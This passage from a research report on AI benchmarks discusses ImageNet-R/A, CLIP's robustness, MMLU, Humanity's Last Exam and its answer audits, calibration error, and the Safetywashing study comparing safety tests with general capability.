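The conclusion about pretraining is less certain. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images lowered ResNet-50's error on renditions only slightly, to 62.8%. But pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures cut the error of a larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 57.5% to 24.2%. The team discounted this result because Instagram is full of artistic renditions, and wrote that without examining the pictures they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a real distribution shift for that model. The same doubt arose on a larger scale a year later.

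### CLIP and effective robustness

In early 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, so it can be evaluated on ImageNet's tests without having been trained on ImageNet. This is called zero-shot classification.

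The paper compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The ResNet-101's scores on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R come from the papers that introduced the two tests, and the other figures come from OpenAI. Google had trained EfficientNet-L2 on 300 million additional images.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | about 76 | 4.7 | 39.3 |
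| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 88.3 | 84.9 | 74.7 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 77.2 | 88.9 |
| CLIP, adapted to ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.3 | 84.2 |

Zero-shot CLIP beat the ResNet by about 72 points on ImageNet-A and 50 on ImageNet-R. CLIP scored higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but ImageNet-R has only 200 classes to choose from, so the higher score doesn't show that drawings are easier to classify than photographs. Less than two years after ImageNet-A appeared, the best model was within about five points of the estimated human score.

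Effective robustness, a model's accuracy beyond what its ImageNet score predicts, rests on the same kind of comparison. To get the prediction $\beta(a)$ from the ordinary accuracy $a$, Taori and colleagues transformed both accuracies so that the fitted curve became a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(a)}{1-\beta(a)} = m\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a} + b$$

The fit determines $m$ and $b$. On this scale, an increase from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 50% to 68%, which reflects how hard the last few points are to gain.

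Effective robustness alone can mislead, because a change in training may leave a model above the line simply by lowering its ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also used relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial attacks narrowed the accuracy gap between photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 points. But it also more than tripled the model's error on photographs and lowered its accuracy on renditions from 36.1% to 31.4%, a relative robustness of −4.7 points.

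The last CLIP row in the table shows the results after OpenAI's researchers trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on seven natural shifts fell slightly, and effective robustness almost disappeared. Most of that loss comes from the higher ImageNet score, which raises the accuracy that the line predicts. The adapted model still recognises 84.2% of the renditions, far more than the ResNet does. Effective robustness is therefore useful for checking whether a gain on photographs carries over, but it is a poor guide to which of two models to use on drawings.

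### Whether renditions are still unfamiliar

ImageNet-R was designed for models trained only on photographs, but CLIP was trained on data from the web, where cartoons and paintings are common. In the CLIP paper, OpenAI attributed the model's large gain on ImageNet-R to the "creative content" that its training data probably contained.

It also gave an example of what happens when such content is missing from the training data. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classified only 88.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, while a simple linear method using raw pixels classified 92.5%. The researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no similar images. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on a dataset so varied that nearly everything will be in-distribution.

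Later work supports the view that training data matter more for robustness than the training method. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same ImageNet images, with captions added for the CLIP models. The CLIP models were no more robust than the classifiers, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

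But varied data could help either because the model saw near-copies of the test images or because it learned more general features. OpenAI's own check for duplicates across 35 datasets found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. That check does not settle which explanation is right, because a cartoon lighthouse in the training data could help a model recognise a different cartoon lighthouse.

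Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, investigated this with the web images in LAION-400M. They measured the similarity $s$ between two images by comparing the features that a CLIP model computes for them, which reflect both subject and style. For each test image $t_i$, they found the closest match in a training set $D$:

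$$s_i(D) = \max_{x \in D} s(t_i, x)$$

Images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch generally had closer matches in LAION than in ImageNet's training set. About 3.1% of the sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches without a similar training image and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

This correlation doesn't prove that the close matches caused the high scores, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP again without them. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet image was. Suppose a cartoon lighthouse has a similarity of 0.60 to its closest ImageNet photograph. They would delete a LAION cartoon with a similarity of 0.85 but could keep a drawing at 0.55. Afterwards, the test images were no closer to the LAION data than to ImageNet.

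CLIP's accuracy dropped on some of the tests but remained high overall. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar training images cannot fully explain CLIP's results and that other properties of the data must matter.

This is good evidence that CLIP doesn't depend on near-copies, but weaker evidence that ImageNet-R is still out-of-distribution for such models. The pruning removed the closest matches but left other renditions in the training data, and a model could still learn from these how cartoonists and embroiderers depict things. A high score on ImageNet-R therefore shows that a model can recognise objects in art, but no longer that it can handle a kind of image it wasn't trained on, which was the programme's original concern.

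### Selecting images against one model

ImageNet-A has a different weakness. It was built from photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, which guaranteed that model a low score. Another model may score higher merely because it makes different mistakes.

Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On test sets that hadn't been filtered against a model, accuracy dropped less at first, but later models closed the gap slowly. Taori and colleagues concluded that filtering against a model doesn't necessarily produce a harder distribution shift.

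They pointed to a precedent in language research. Rowan Zellers and colleagues had filtered Swag, a test of common sense, to make it hard for existing models. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%.

The bend also makes ImageNet-A nearly useless for comparing weaker models. AlexNet scored 1.8% and DenseNet-121 2.2%, although AlexNet makes far more errors on ordinary photographs.

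Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues partly answered the objection by showing that every model they tested did badly on the photographs, including vision transformers, which work quite differently from ResNet-50. If the photographs exposed only ResNet-50's peculiarities, networks with other designs should have classified them fairly well, so the networks of the time evidently shared many weaknesses. This supports treating ImageNet-A as a collection of real failures, but the rise in scores on it still exaggerates how fast models became more reliable in general. ImageNet-R avoids this problem because people chose its images without using a classifier.

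### Later use and the link to the programme

Both tests became part of a standard set. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) averages accuracy over five natural shifts: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and in unusual positions. The 2022 study of CLIP's training data uses the same five. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) describes ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C as tests of general robustness for visual state space models, a newer type of network.

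Researchers still cite the papers behind both tests. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), a study of whether small improvements on ImageNet carry over to similar datasets, cites both, along with the 2016 paper that introduced MSP. Citations are weaker evidence of use than published scores, and this report has less evidence of current use for these tests than for ImageNet-C.

Both tests are directly linked to the programme. In his thesis, Hendrycks presented them as a continuation of the work on ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-A appeared in 2019, while the programme was still under way. But similar tests would have existed without it. ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet all date from 2019. ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, and its annotation interface was adapted from ImageNetV2's. Language researchers were already using models to filter test questions, although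 Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues were apparently the first to build an image dataset that way.

Of the three tests, ImageNet-O draws the most on earlier detector research, since MSP determined which images went into it. It is also the only one outside the standard set of five, which measures just whether models label familiar objects correctly.

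## MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam: tests of broad knowledge

In September 2020, a few months after ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and six co-authors released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). It tests what language models know, whereas the ImageNet tests measure how well a classifier recognises objects. MMLU is probably better known than anything else the programme's members have built, and it led to a harder test called Humanity's Last Exam. The case that the programme's benchmarks lasted therefore depends largely on whether these two tests should count as its products.

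### How MMLU works

Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to close a gap in how researchers tested language models. The models learned from all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but existing tests covered mostly linguistic skills and everyday common sense. Those tests also soon became too easy. Top models beat the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year. They came close to human level on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, about a year after its release.

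*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested specialised knowledge. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools use for admissions. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has at least 100 test questions. One medical question requires choosing which of four blood vessels, if damaged, would explain a man's low calcium level after thyroid surgery.

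MMLU doesn't require training on similar questions. A program gives the model up to five solved examples, followed by a new question from the same subject. It then reads the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the answer. Random guessing would score about 25%.

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, scored 43.9% on MMLU. The three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other question-answering datasets, had the best score in the paper, 48.9%. Workers recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site got 34.5% of the questions right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get 89.8%, based on the scores of the top 5% of exam takers where available and educated guesses for the rest.

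GPT-3's results were uneven. It got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and it did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). It could complete a description of the order of operations in arithmetic but did not consistently follow that order. In the paper's clearest connection to AI safety, Hendrycks and colleagues were especially worried by low scores on law and moral scenarios, because they considered these subjects crucial for aligning future systems with human values.

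### From 44% to saturation

Hendrycks and colleagues thought MMLU was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". It remained useful for about four years. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and by mid-2024 models from several companies scored about 88%. In January 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading models exceeded 90%, which is slightly above the estimate for experts.

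The remaining gap is smaller than it looks, because some of the official answers are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject, and they found faults in more than 9% of these 5,700 questions. After accounting for the different sizes of the subjects, the estimate for the whole test was 6.49%. A model that answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score about 93.5%, so models above 90% have little room to improve.

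The faults have several causes. Some questions lost part of their text when the students copied them, such as one in econometrics that refers to an "equation 16" it doesn't include. In a formal logic question, $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ is marked correct but $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ is marked wrong, though they mean the same. Virology was the worst subject. The experts found faults in 57% of its questions, and for 33% the official answer was wrong.

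Faults on this scale distort comparisons between models. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without faults. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moved from 16th place to joint first when only those questions were counted, although the second ranking covered only ten models. The effect is much smaller across all 57 subjects, because virology is an extreme case.

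Contamination is another problem, because a model whose training data included the test questions and answers could score highly from memory. Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-3 for this, reasoning that memorised questions should be unusually predictable to the model and that it should tend to answer them correctly. Instead, accuracy was lower in subjects with more predictable questions, with a correlation of −0.43 when GPT-3 saw no solved examples. This is reassuring about GPT-3, but averages over whole subjects could hide a few memorised questions, and the check can't cover later models.

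Gema and colleagues found possible signs of memorisation in those later models. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model is unlikely to reach a wrong official answer by working through the question, so a model that gives that answer may have learned it from a copy of the test.

In 2024, Yubo Wang and colleagues released MMLU-Pro, a successor with about 12,000 harder questions and up to ten answer choices for each. Having more choices makes guessing less likely to succeed. A model that can answer 80% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 85% on average with four choices, but 82% with ten. MMLU-Pro may not last much longer than the original, however. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on a website that tracks benchmark results, puts the top models at about 91% on MMLU-Pro and describes the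 test as "saturating".

MMLU still has some uses that don't require it to separate the best models. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for checking whether additional training makes a language model less safe, includes it as a measure of general knowledge. Researchers can use it to check whether a safety method has damaged the model's other abilities. But this doesn't show that companies still report MMLU scores for new models in 2026, and they have little reason to if all the leading models score about the same.

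Scores also rose sharply on MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions that Hendrycks and several of his MMLU co-authors released in 2021. The best model they tested solved about 7% of the problems. In 2024, OpenAI reported a score of about 95% for its o1 model.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Hendrycks has said that he got the idea for a harder test from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought that tests such as MMLU were too easy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, built Humanity's Last Exam together and released it in January 2025. Phan and Gatti are two of the paper's four joint first authors, and Hendrycks is one of its three senior authors.

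The public version of Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. About 41% are in mathematics. Only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and most of the others require a short, exact answer. For example, one question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to check whether a model does better on the public questions than on ones it can't have seen.

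Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The organisers also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

Each question first had to be too hard for a panel of leading models. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but at most one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and the organisers and a second group of reviewers made the final selection. The organisers later removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web.

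The table shows some of the first results from Phan and colleagues, followed by Scale AI's results of May 1, 2026, as given in an online encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*. All figures are percentages. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
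| GPT-4o | 2025 paper | 2.7 | 89 |
| Grok 2 | 2025 paper | 3.0 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 paper | 4.1 | 84 |
| o1 | 2025 paper | 8.0 | 83 |
| o3-mini (high), text questions only | 2025 paper | 13.4 | 80 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2026 | 4.5 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4 | 51 |

The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly by design. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were among the models used to screen the questions, so the test had the same bias as ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. But Grok 2, which wasn't used for screening, scored only 3.0%, which suggests that the questions were hard for more than the few models that screened them. Phan and colleagues warned that small gains near zero mean little.

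*Humanity's Last Exam* described it as plausible that a model would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. In May 2026, the best model on Scale AI's list was still slightly below 50%. *Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026 under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

In September 2026, the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. In early results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 80.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 72.2%. These scores aren't comparable with those on the full test, because the selection changes the difficulty and the number of faulty questions. The strongest models seem to be approaching the limit, although one recent model from Nvidia scored only 8.8%.

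### The dispute over wrong answers

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions with its own literature-search agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

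The audit's criticism of the selection process has merit, because screening out questions that models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose contributors submit 100 questions, five of which have wrong official answers, and models correctly answer 76 of the other 95. Screening removes those 76 and leaves 19 sound questions. It will probably keep all five faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. In that case, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

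Expert review should have removed many of these, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to check a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also drew attention to this. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They commissioned another review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. Several experts reviewed each question, and its author could respond. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's. From a sample of 200 questions, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. Sampling error alone makes that estimate uncertain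 by about five points either way.

They gave several reasons why outsiders might wrongly reject an answer. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. Some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search may not find. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, even if none is perfect.

These are reasonable objections to the figure of 30%, but the organisers' own figure is still high. Unpublished experience is also a weak basis for an official answer, because nobody else can check it. The organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update as people reported errors.

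A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all subjects. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised and accepted another 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. The questions in the last two groups, almost three-quarters of the total, did not necessarily have wrong answers. The team could revise a question's wording or worked solution as well as its answer, and it marked a question as uncertain if it lacked the expertise to judge it.

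On average, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. But some of the improvement may reflect how the team found the errors. They used models to find questions where the models strongly disagreed with the official answer, so they were more likely to notice errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them. Alibaba also develops its own language models. Even so, both audits and the organisers' reviews found enough faulty questions to make differences of a few points between models hard to interpret.

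### What the calibration error measures

Both MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam come with a measure of something besides knowledge. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The measure that links the two tests is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. A program sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and, for each group $b$, compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

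$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right)^2}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in the group and $N$ is the total number of answers. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than small ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 very hard questions. It gives 80 answers with 95% confidence, and eight of them are right. It gives the other 20 with 60% confidence, and all are wrong:

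| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 8 | 10% | 85 points |
| 60% | 20 | 0 | 0% | 60 points |

The calibration error is

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.85^2 + 0.2 \times 0.60^2} \approx 0.81$$

or 81%, with an accuracy of 8%. The o1 model's actual results were very similar. If the model had given confidences of 10% and 0% instead, its calibration error would have been zero, but its accuracy would still have been 8%.

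Unlike the Humanity's Last Exam paper, Hendrycks and colleagues measured confidence on MMLU by the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its chosen letter. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3's average confidence in some subjects differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, and its RMS calibration error on elementary mathematics was 19.4%. With examples, the largest difference for a subject fell to 14 points. GPT-3 also answered with 97.5% confidence that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes, when they contain 23 pairs.

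Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam are not multiple choice, so Phan and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence from 0% to 100%. The first models tested had calibration errors of 73% to 89%, much larger than GPT-3's on elementary mathematics, mainly because they were nearly always wrong but still gave high confidence scores.

The lower errors of 2026 are not necessarily a sign of better judgement. A model that always gives the same confidence has a calibration error equal to the gap between that confidence and its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46.4% and an error of 51%, about what it would have scored if it had given 97% confidence for every answer. Its error could therefore be lower than o1's only because it gets more questions right. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate but had an error of only 38%, so its average confidence must have been below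 97%.

Phan and colleagues treated high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination (made-up answers). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two counterexamples. A model that always makes up an answer and gives it 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but gives 0% confidence has an error of 100%, although it never hallucinates. Calibration error therefore doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates, though it is still useful for judging whether to trust the model's stated confidence.

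Calibration also differs from detection, which is measured here by AUROC and depends only on the order of the scores. In the worked example, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 61%. Lowering the two confidences to 10% and 0% removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC at 61%.

### Whether the tests came from the programme

The calibration measure is the best evidence of a link, because it carried over from the programme to tests of knowledge. The MMLU paper cites the Outlier Exposure paper as a source for the RMS calibration error. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues took their code for the measure from the paper on PixMix, the image-training method that Hendrycks had recommended in his thesis.

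The link is narrow, though. The MMLU paper also cited a 2019 paper by Ananya Kumar and colleagues for the same measure, and Chuan Guo and colleagues had drawn attention to poor calibration in neural networks in 2017. Both tests would still work without measuring calibration error, and would probably be just as well known. Zhai and colleagues observe that people usually report a single score for Humanity's Last Exam, typically accuracy.

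The work on robustness also had some influence on MMLU's design. For most earlier benchmarks, researchers trained and tested models on the same kind of questions, so a model could score well by learning quirks of the dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues gave exam questions to models that had learned from ordinary text, and cited the ImageNet-A paper on the danger of such shortcuts. They described UnifiedQA's result as performance under distribution shift. But GPT-3 had already made it practical to test models without task-specific training, and OpenAI's researchers had tested it this way on many tasks a few months earlier.

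Humanity's Last Exam resembles ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O more closely than MMLU does. For all three, researchers used models to reject items that were too easy and people to check the rest. MMLU and the exam also fit the design rules that Hendrycks set out in 2022, such as giving a single score and starting with a task that current models do badly on. But language researchers had already used the same approach, and Humanity's Last Exam cites several of their projects.

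Five of MMLU's seven authors had worked on the Outlier Exposure or ImageNet-A papers, and one of them, Mantas Mazeika, later helped to organise Humanity's Last Exam. Hendrycks had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, while he worked on MMLU. Their earlier research may have helped the group build a large test quickly, but it could equally have helped with almost anything they did next.

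The first argument against crediting the programme is that the tests measure something different. MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam score models on correct answers to academic questions. Neither includes unfamiliar inputs that a model should flag, and neither gives credit in its main score for declining to answer when unsure, as the programme's researchers wanted classifiers to do.

The motive for building these tests also came from outside anomaly detection. Hendrycks and colleagues presented MMLU as a response to rapid progress on GLUE, SuperGLUE and tests of common sense. Other groups were already giving models exam questions. Peter Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI had published a test of school science questions in 2018, and in 2019 they reported on a system that passed a New York State science exam. Without MMLU, someone would probably have assembled a broad exam within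 a year or two once GPT-3 could answer questions without special training, though perhaps with different subjects.

The same applies to Humanity's Last Exam. By the time it appeared, David Rein and colleagues had published GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the research organisation Epoch AI had worked with mathematicians on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The exam was broader than either, but several groups had seen that MMLU was becoming too easy for models and were writing expert questions to replace it.

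The claim about the programme's legacy depends heavily on whether MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and MATH are counted. MMLU had more than 100 million downloads by July 2024, and for several years it was a standard way to compare language models. Without these three, the programme's lasting benchmarks are tests for image classifiers, above all ImageNet-C. These are evidence that some of the programme's datasets lasted, but not that they shaped how people measure the language models that now dominate the field.

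Even if MMLU counts, it only partly supports the claim that datasets outlast methods. It stopped separating the best models after about four years, while researchers still compare new detectors with the softmax baseline from 2016.

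## Whether the benchmarks measure safety or general ability

A benchmark can stay in use for years without making AI any safer. One criticism is that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable in general, so the progress would have come anyway. The other is that tests of broad ability, such as MMLU and MATH, give developers a target and so help to make models more capable. Hendrycks had the idea for the main study behind the first criticism, and he was the first author of both MMLU and MATH.

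### Comparing safety scores with ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which tests capture something other than general ability. Their term "safetywashing" means presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. Their main analysis covered 26 chat models, which are language models trained to follow instructions. They recorded the models' scores on 12 tests of ability, including MMLU, MATH and several tests of common sense, in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test.

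They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. With $PC_1$ for the list of weights, the score of model $i$ is

$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

If there were only two tests and their scores tended to rise together, each test would have a weight of 0.71. A model 1.2 standard deviations above average on one test and 0.8 above on the other would then score 1.41. In the real data, a single score calculated this way accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

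Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, with higher results always meaning safer. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If no models are tied, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, or 80%.

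For comparison, the tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

### Which tests follow ability

The table shows some of the results for chat models and image classifiers. For image tests, ability means accuracy on ImageNet. For calibration, it means accuracy on the same dataset used to measure calibration.

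| Test | Intended subject | Correlation with ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising objects in hard photographs | 97.9 |
| Brier score, MMLU | Calibration | 95.5 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 |
| GPQA | Supervising models that know more than people | 77.7 |
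| RMS calibration error, MMLU | Calibration | 20.1 |
| RMS calibration error, ImageNet | Calibration | 15.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4 |
| PGD | Resisting tiny malicious changes to an image | −41.8 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5 |

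Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure general ability. Hendrycks and his collaborators had built several of the benchmarks, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A, where scores closely follow ability, and MACHIAVELLI, where they do not.

The figure for ImageNet-A comes from 63 ordinary classifiers, which ImageNet-A and ImageNet rank almost identically. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the test may have measured something distinct in earlier models. It can still do so in unusual cases, such as CLIP and a ResNet-101, which were about equally accurate on ImageNet but more than 70 points apart on ImageNet-A. One such exception hardly affects a correlation across 63 models, so the result shows that ImageNet-A seldom changes the ranking, but two particular models may still differ greatly on it.

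Ren and colleagues used ImageNet-C as a warning, though it was not among the benchmarks they correlated with ability. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich had proposed scoring it with relative mCE, which subtracts the errors a model makes on clean images. Later researchers gradually moved from such controls to measures that follow ability more closely. Ren and colleagues concluded that asking people to use a test in a certain way has little effect, and that the control has to be part of the score.

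They also left out anomaly detection because they considered it one of the areas without well-established benchmarks. Researchers in that area commonly compare detectors on the same classifier, which removes differences in classifier ability. But the 2016 softmax score improved considerably when the classifier was a much larger pretrained model, so a comparison across classifiers might reveal the same dependence on ability.

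### Two measures of calibration

The calibration results show how much depends on the formula. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. If we consider only the model's confidence $c$ in its chosen answer, and write $a(c)$ for the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the score splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(a(c)-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[a(c)(1-a(c))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

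The refinement term shrinks as a model gets nearly everything right, whether or not its confidence is accurate. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always gives 85% confidence. Its calibration term is 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.0475, for a total of 0.0575. Another model is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence. Its calibration term is 0, but its refinement term is 0.25, so its total is much worse than the first model's. The RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration term alone, so it correctly ranks the second model as better calibrated.

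This is good news for the programme, because Hendrycks and his colleagues had used the RMS error in the Outlier Exposure paper and again for MMLU. But the evidence that the error is independent of accuracy is weaker than the table suggests. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, the correlation for chat models was 47.9%, above the 40% limit for "low". After Ren and colleagues adjusted each model's confidence with a temperature setting, the correlation fell to −7.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, too, higher accuracy alone can lower the error.

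### What a high correlation shows

The correlations are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. If the models were independent and there were no real relationship, chance would still produce a correlation beyond about 39% in either direction one time in 20. The models also weren't independent, since eight were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. The large correlations in the table are convincing, but the difference between 30% and 45% means little.

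Scores for safety and general ability could also rise together without one producing the other, if the companies with the most computing power spend the most on safety training too. To check the role of scale, Ren and colleagues estimated the computation used to train 21 of the models, mostly from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Scores on ETHICS had a correlation of 81.6% with computation, and scores on TruthfulQA 83.1%. This supports the charge that simply training larger models would have raised the scores.

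A property can still matter for safety if it improves with general ability. A model that makes fewer mistakes in medicine, for example, is safer to consult. But Ren and colleagues argued that if larger models will fix a problem, safety researchers should work on something else. They also warned that greater ability can reduce errors while making misuse more dangerous.

"Safetywashing" acknowledged that a low or negative correlation with general ability doesn't make a test good. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with the score inverted, so that models score higher when they answer fewer questions correctly. Any knowledge test scored this way would be expected to have a strong negative correlation with general ability. WMDP measures ability as directly as MMLU does. It is useful for safety because it can be used to check whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge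 from a model.

These findings also date from 2024. Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis as training methods change, because a new method can change whether a safety property correlates with scale.

### MMLU and MATH as targets

The second charge concerns what Hendrycks and Woodside called capabilities externalities, gains in general ability that result from work meant to improve safety. In their 2022 series, they told safety researchers to avoid these gains because such gains could hasten artificial general intelligence. They thought researchers could easily avoid them in more than a dozen lines of work.

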